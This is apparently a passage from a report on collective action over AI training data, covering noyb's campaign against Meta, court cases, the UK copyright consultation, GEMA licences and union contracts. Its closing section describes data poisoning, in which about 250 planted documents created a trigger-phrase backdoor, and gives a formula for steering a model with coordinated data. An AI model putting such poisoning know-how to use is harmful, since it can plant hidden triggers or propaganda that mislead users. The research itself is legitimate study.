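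Some former advisers want to move the decision outside the companies. The political theorist Hélène Landemore, who advised OpenAI on its grants, argues in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI developers and national governments. A campaign called Citizens' Track on AI similarly wants citizens' deliberation to be part of international AI governance. Independence would stop a developer from choosing the questions or privately shelving an answer it dislikes. But the assembly would have no power over developers unless they signed a commitment to follow its decisions or governments made them do so.

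## Acting together over data: complaints, court cases, licences and coordinated action

Regulators and courts can force a developer to change its plans, and groups have brought both of them objections that people would otherwise have made individually. Other groups have negotiated licences and union contracts, and researchers have worked out how a small group could change a model's behaviour through the data its members supply. Collective action has delayed training, halted a change in the law and won money, but it has less often changed how a model behaves.

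### The campaign against Meta in Europe

In June 2024, Meta told European users that a new privacy policy would let it use their data for AI from 26 June. On 6 June, noyb complained to data protection authorities in 11 countries and asked them to use the GDPR's urgency procedure, which lets an authority act without waiting for the usual joint process. *AI hot mess* (Pesch, 2025) recounts that noyb objected because the policy covered non-public data and gave users no way to withdraw their data later. Meta soon replied that it would use only public content and wouldn't train its Llama models on content from minors. On 14 June, the Irish regulator, which leads EU supervision of Meta, announced that the company had agreed to pause its plan.

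noyb (2024) presented the pause as a response to its complaints, but also thought that other regulators had pushed back in the preceding days. According to the DPC, Meta had told it about the plans in March, and it had raised concerns of its own. The complaints probably helped, since they gave 11 authorities a reason to take a position within days, but they weren't the only pressure on Meta.

Meta began training on 27 May 2025, 11 months after the policy's original date. In the meantime, the DPC obtained an opinion from the European Data Protection Board on how to judge AI training. Meta improved its form and notices, and agreed to remove identifying details and to filter both its training data and its models' output.

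On 12 May, a German consumer organisation, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop the training before it began. It sought an interim injunction, a temporary ban granted before a full trial. The court refused on 23 May. It accepted that Meta could rely on legitimate interests, and counted users' ability to object in Meta's favour. Taylor Wessing (2025) suggests that other companies can learn from the court's reasoning.

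Pesch, a law professor, thinks the court gave too much weight to a one-page statement, with no mention of any GDPR provision, that the DPC published the night before the hearing. Pesch also reports, based on accounts from two people who attended, one of them from the claimant's side, that the judges reversed the view they had expressed at the hearing. Hamburg's data protection authority had told the court it would start an urgency procedure against the training, but dropped the plan after the ruling.

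The refusal was final, but PwC Legal notes that it rested on a summary assessment and that a full case could end differently. noyb's *Meta AI* (2025) makes the same point and adds that a claimant has to prove much more to get an interim injunction than in a full case.

SOMI, a Dutch foundation, applied to another German court for an injunction on 27 June, a month after training began. The court dismissed the application in August because the matter was no longer urgent. Tar (2025), in *Meta sees German injunction bid over AI training rejected in privacy case*, reports that court documents nevertheless described the training as a likely breach of EU privacy law. A group that wants an injunction against training therefore has to be ready to sue in the few weeks between a company's announcement and the start of training.

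It also needs an announcement. Pesch gives Meta some credit for making one, because X users mostly learned from a viral post that X was already training its Grok model on their tweets.

### What the campaign won that forms could not

| Measure | Whom it covered | How long it lasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objection form | People who sent it, for their own accounts | All later training |
| Pause | All of Meta's EU users | 11 months |
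| Filters and removal of identifying details | Anyone whose details appear in the data | As long as Meta keeps them |
| Court order against the training, if a group wins one | Everyone the order covers | Until a court or new law changes it |

If Meta's 274 million EU users objected at the same 7% rate as the British chatbot users surveyed earlier, the forms would cover about 19 million people. The pause covered all 274 million, including people who had never heard of the plans. But it only postponed the training, and once it ended, Meta could use the old posts of everyone who hadn't objected. For the 19 million who objected, the form would have achieved more in the end than the pause.

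The filters cover cases that the form does not. A woman can't use her own objection to withdraw a friend's post that mentions her phone number, but a filter that removes phone numbers protects her without her having to do anything. How well it protects her depends on how many numbers it misses, and the DPC's statement gives no figures.

The campaign and the forms also affected each other. The pause gave people almost a year longer to object, and the DPC pressed Meta to make the form easier to use. The form that Pesch saw in September 2025 covered people's interactions with Meta's AI features as well as their public posts. But a better form also helped Meta in court. When judges weigh a company's interests against its users', an easy way to refuse makes the training look less intrusive, which can make it easier for the company to train on the data of everyone who doesn't object.

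### Where the class actions stand

An EU directive lets approved organisations sue on behalf of consumers. They can seek an injunction, which stops a practice for everyone, or redress, usually money. In May 2025, noyb sent Meta a formal demand to stop and raised the prospect of both. Brussels Signal's *Meta takes on European digital rights watchdog over user data* (2025) reported that a company spokesperson described the demand as part of an effort by "a vocal minority of activist groups" to delay AI.

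Eighteen months later, in November 2026, noyb had still not sued and listed its injunction against Meta's training as "Planned". In *Annual Report 2025 out now!*, noyb calls collective redress its main new approach to enforcement, but its first such case is against an Austrian credit agency.

Other organisations have taken Meta to court over its use of data for AI. A list of Austrian collective actions from verbraucherrecht.at (2026) includes a suit dated 20 August 2025 to stop Meta from training AI on Facebook and Instagram data. The list showed no outcome as of 3 June 2026. In Germany, SOMI began a collective action for damages against Meta in February 2026, according to MLex's *Meta faces German lawsuit over AI data use, manipulative chatbot design* (2026).

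A ruling in another case may make SOMI's task harder. A Dutch consumer organisation had sued X for at least €750 per German user over tracking and a data leak. On 30 April 2026, Berlin's Court of Appeal held that the organisation couldn't bundle the claims because each person's harm depended on circumstances such as how sensitive the data was and how much the person worried. Gibson Dunn's *German Court Rejects Collective Damages Claim Under GDPR* (2026) notes that Germany's highest civil court could still overturn the ruling, and that an Amsterdam court allowed such collective claims in 2025.

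The ruling matters because a group gets much of its bargaining power from the threat of damages, and most of that threat disappears if each person has to prove their own distress. Few people would sue Meta on their own for €500, but noyb calculates that €500 for each EU user would come to €137 billion. noyb has a reason to choose a large figure, but even a 1% chance of paying it would be worth €1.4 billion to avoid.

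American claimants face a related problem. Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims* reports that, in a proposed class action over facial data in Illinois, Meta argues that the claimants can't show it used their particular photos. An organisation seeking an injunction can largely avoid this problem because it challenges the practice itself.

Class actions can produce large payments where the evidence is good. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, to settle a lawsuit by authors over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, so Anthropic was paying for piracy, not for training as such. The settlement required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files but not the models it had trained. It also excluded books without a timely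 US copyright registration.

Publishers can also act together against terms that each would have to accept or reject alone. In October 2026, Norwegian publishers sued Meta over new terms for business accounts on Facebook and Instagram. They say the terms could let Meta collect articles, images and videos from their websites without permission (Euronews, *Norwegian media sue Meta over plans to use their journalism for AI*, 2026).

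### Britain's consultation on copyright

In December 2024, the British government proposed to let developers train on copyrighted works unless the rightholder opted out. It asked the public to compare this with three alternatives and received 11,520 responses, according to *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament* (Wilkins, 2026). More than 10,000 people and organisations used the online form, and the government published their preferences in a progress statement in December 2025.

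| Option | Support |
| --- | --- |
| Require a licence in all cases | 88% |
| Leave the law as it is | 7% |
| Allow training unless the rightholder opts out | 3% |
| Allow training with no opt-out | 0.5% |

These figures don't measure public opinion, because people chose whether to respond, and musicians, authors and newspapers had campaigned hard against the proposal. More than 1,000 musicians released a silent album in protest on the day the consultation closed. People who only wanted better chatbots had little reason to fill in a long form about copyright.

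The campaign nevertheless changed the government's position. In March 2026, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the government "no longer has a preferred option", Computer Weekly reported in *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI*. The government explained its thinking in its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). After the House of Lords repeatedly voted for stronger transparency rules, Parliament had required the government to publish the report within nine months, and it did so on the last day allowed.

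There was about one response for every 5,000 British adults. If the same people had each sent an objection form to a developer, the company would hardly have noticed. A small number of people can have more influence on a government, because it needs votes in Parliament and wants to avoid a public fight with famous musicians. The government's decision also affects every author, including those who did nothing.

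The campaigners stopped a proposal but did not get the law they wanted. Osborne Clarke reported after the announcement that all options remained open and that the government would gather more evidence on licensing, transparency and enforcement. In the meantime the existing law stayed in place, which only 7% of online respondents had chosen. That law gives little protection against training abroad. Getty Images dropped the claim about training from its case against Stability AI in 2025 because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in Britain.

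### Collective licences

A collecting society manages rights for many authors or composers. Members transfer certain rights to it, and it sells licences and divides the money among them. This solves some of the problems of individual bargaining, because a developer can make one agreement for thousands of works, and the society can afford to sue if the developer refuses to pay.

GEMA, the German society for composers and music publishers, began offering a licence for AI music generators in 2024. GEMA asks for 30% of the provider's net income from the service, with a minimum payment, and a further share when people later use the generated music. If a music generator earned €100 million net a year and GEMA divided its 30% equally among 100,000 members, each would get €300 a year. That is far more than the 60 cents each Reddit user would get in the earlier example, because a specialised service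 would share its income with a fairly small group. In practice, GEMA wouldn't divide the money equally, so well-known composers would probably receive much more than others.

Sweden's society, STIM, launched a similar licence in September 2025, and the start-up Songfox was the first to take it up. Developers pay licence fees and a share of revenue, and they have to use software that traces generated music back to the songs that influenced it. Payments depend partly on how well that software works, which is hard for a composer to check.

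A licence is worth little if developers can train without one, so GEMA has also gone to court. On 31 July 2026, a Munich court ruled in its favour against Suno, an American company whose model generates songs, in a case about six well-known works, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* explains that the court found the model had memorised the songs and could reproduce them in response to fairly simple prompts. The court held that the exception for text and data mining doesn't cover such copies. On that reasoning, composers of memorised songs wouldn't need to have opted out first.

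In GEMA's case, the court also accepted jurisdiction over Suno's training in the United States. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* points out that this route is open only to collecting societies, so a composer suing alone could not have used it.

In return, members give up some control. The judgment of LG München I (2026) quotes agreements in which members transfer to GEMA the exclusive right to use their works in AI systems, including for training. Members who sign one can't license a song to a start-up themselves, and if they want no training on their work, they have to withdraw the right or hope that GEMA won't license it.

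An ordinary collective licence covers only works whose owners have joined the scheme. Several countries also allow extended collective licences, under which a society that represents enough authors in a field can license the work of non-members unless they opt out. This is convenient for developers and can bring money to authors who never joined. But non-members who object must again opt out, although the society rather than the developer makes the initial decision to include their work. Spain proposed such a scheme for AI training in November 2024 and withdrew it two months later after authors and artists protested.

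### Union agreements

Unions can win terms by threatening to withhold work as well as data. In 2023, about 11,500 American film and television writers went on strike for 148 days. Under the three-year contract that followed, a studio can't make a writer use AI, must tell a writer if material it provides came from AI, and can't treat AI text as a reason to reduce the writer's credit or pay.

The writers got much less on training. The two sides couldn't agree on whether studios may train models on scripts, so the contract only preserves the union's right to argue that this isn't allowed. Studios usually own the copyright in the scripts they commission, so a writer often can't legally block a training deal the studio makes.

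The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, won firmer control over digital replicas of its members in its 2023 contract. A studio needs an actor's consent to make a replica and has to describe how it intends to use it. If the replica does work the actor would otherwise have done in the same production, the studio pays for the days the actor would have worked.

These contracts cover only the studios that signed them. OpenAI and Google didn't sign, so the contracts don't stop them from training on a script that a fan has posted online. Novelists and most illustrators are self-employed, so they have no employer to strike against. In the United States, they also risk breaking competition law if they agree on prices.

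Union members can at least vote on the contracts their unions negotiate. Of the writers who voted, 99% approved their contract. Only 78% of voting actors approved theirs, after some members argued that its protections against AI were too weak.

### How a small group can steer a model

The groups described so far try to persuade or force a developer to act. A group might also influence a model directly by coordinating the data its members supply. Moritz Hardt, Eric Mazumdar and colleagues set out a theory of this in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (2023).

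They consider a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, such as CVs by skill. The members of a group all include some recognisable feature in their data, which the theory calls a signal, and pair it with the category they want. The group succeeds if the model learns to put items with the signal in that category. For a model that fits its training data perfectly, the theory guarantees a success rate S of at least:

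S ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) × Δ × ξ

Here α is the group's share of the training data, and ξ is the share of everyone else's data that already contains the signal. Δ, which is at most 1, measures how strongly that other data favours a different category. The guarantee is a little weaker if the model fits the data less well.

Suppose a million people upload CVs, and 1,000 of them coordinate. If 10 other people's CVs happen to contain the signal, the model trains on 1,010 CVs with the signal, and 1,000 of those point to the group's category. If 10,000 other CVs contain the signal, they outnumber the group's CVs by ten to one. The table shows the guarantee when Δ is 1, the hardest case for the group.

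| Group's share of the data | Share of other data with the signal | Guaranteed success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.001% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | None |

When the group is small, the guarantee is roughly 1 − ξ/α, so it depends on how common the group's examples are compared with the signal elsewhere. A group with 0.1% of the data can do better than one with 1% if its signal is rare enough elsewhere. Hardt and colleagues trained a language model more than 2,000 times to sort tens of thousands of CVs from a freelancing platform, and the results closely matched the theory.

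This explains why coordination can achieve what scattered withdrawal can't. If the same 1,000 people withdrew their CVs, the model would still be trained on 999,000 others that show much the same relationship between what people write and what they can do, so it would learn almost the same thing. By coordinating, the group supplies nearly all the evidence on one narrow point.

The power is narrow for the same reason. The group controls what the model does when the signal appears, but has little effect otherwise. Suppose people want a chatbot to answer questions about immigration differently, and 1% of its training text already discusses immigration. A group with 0.1% of the text has no guarantee of success, as the last row of the table shows. Hardt and colleagues also consider groups that want a model to stop relying on a pattern. This generally takes a larger group, because everyone else's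 data still contains the pattern.

#### Tests on language models

The theory concerns classifiers, and chatbots are much more complicated. Some evidence on larger language models comes from security research. In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents could make a model produce nonsense whenever a prompt contained a particular phrase. The number needed was nearly the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on about 20 times as much text as the smallest.

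This fits the theory, since a phrase that appears nowhere else has a ξ of almost zero. But making a model produce nonsense in response to a rare phrase is very different from the influence most objectors want. The experiment with Chinese state media is closer, because the model's political answers changed after further training on 6,400 articles. Unlike the researchers, though, members of the public don't control that stage of training.

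Groups can also interfere with one another. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) tested pairs of groups on language classification and recommendations. In some cases, a group that almost always succeeded alone succeeded only about a quarter of the time when another group was also acting. Other pairs helped each other without meaning to.

*Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) extends the theory to several groups and finds that the outcome depends on their sizes and how far their aims agree. In practice, a group won't know exactly what the others are doing, so *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) derives guarantees that a group can calculate with only partial knowledge of the others' size and strategy.

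#### Organisers, countermeasures and accountability

Even a small share of the data can mean a lot of people. To make up 0.1% of a platform's 50 million users, a group needs 50,000 members who follow the same plan until the next model is trained. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) connects this with the economist Mancur Olson's work on free-riding, or sharing in a benefit without helping to win it. A union or a patients' association has an advantage because it already has members, a way to reach them, and staff.

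Developers can also respond by filtering out coordinated contributions. They already remove duplicates and low-quality text, and a sudden cluster of similar material may look like spam or an attack. *Crowding Out The Noise* finds that differential privacy, a training method that limits how much a model can learn from any one person's data, makes coordinated action harder. Stronger privacy protection for individuals may therefore leave organised groups with less influence.

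A group is less likely to provoke such a response if it supplies material the developer wants. Patients with a rare disease could publish accurate accounts of it, and speakers of a small language could write more in it. The theory suggests that such writing has the most effect where other people have written little. Deliberately misleading data could harm people who rely on the model, including those the group means to help.

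The remaining objection is about who gets to decide. noyb has 5,400 supporting members and wants to stop a practice that affects 274 million people. But its survey suggests that most German users share its aim, and a judge would have to agree that the practice is unlawful. A group that steers a model through its data needs no such approval. The same formula applies to patients who want better medical answers, a company promoting a product and a government spreading propaganda. People who use the model may never learn that any of them has succeeded.
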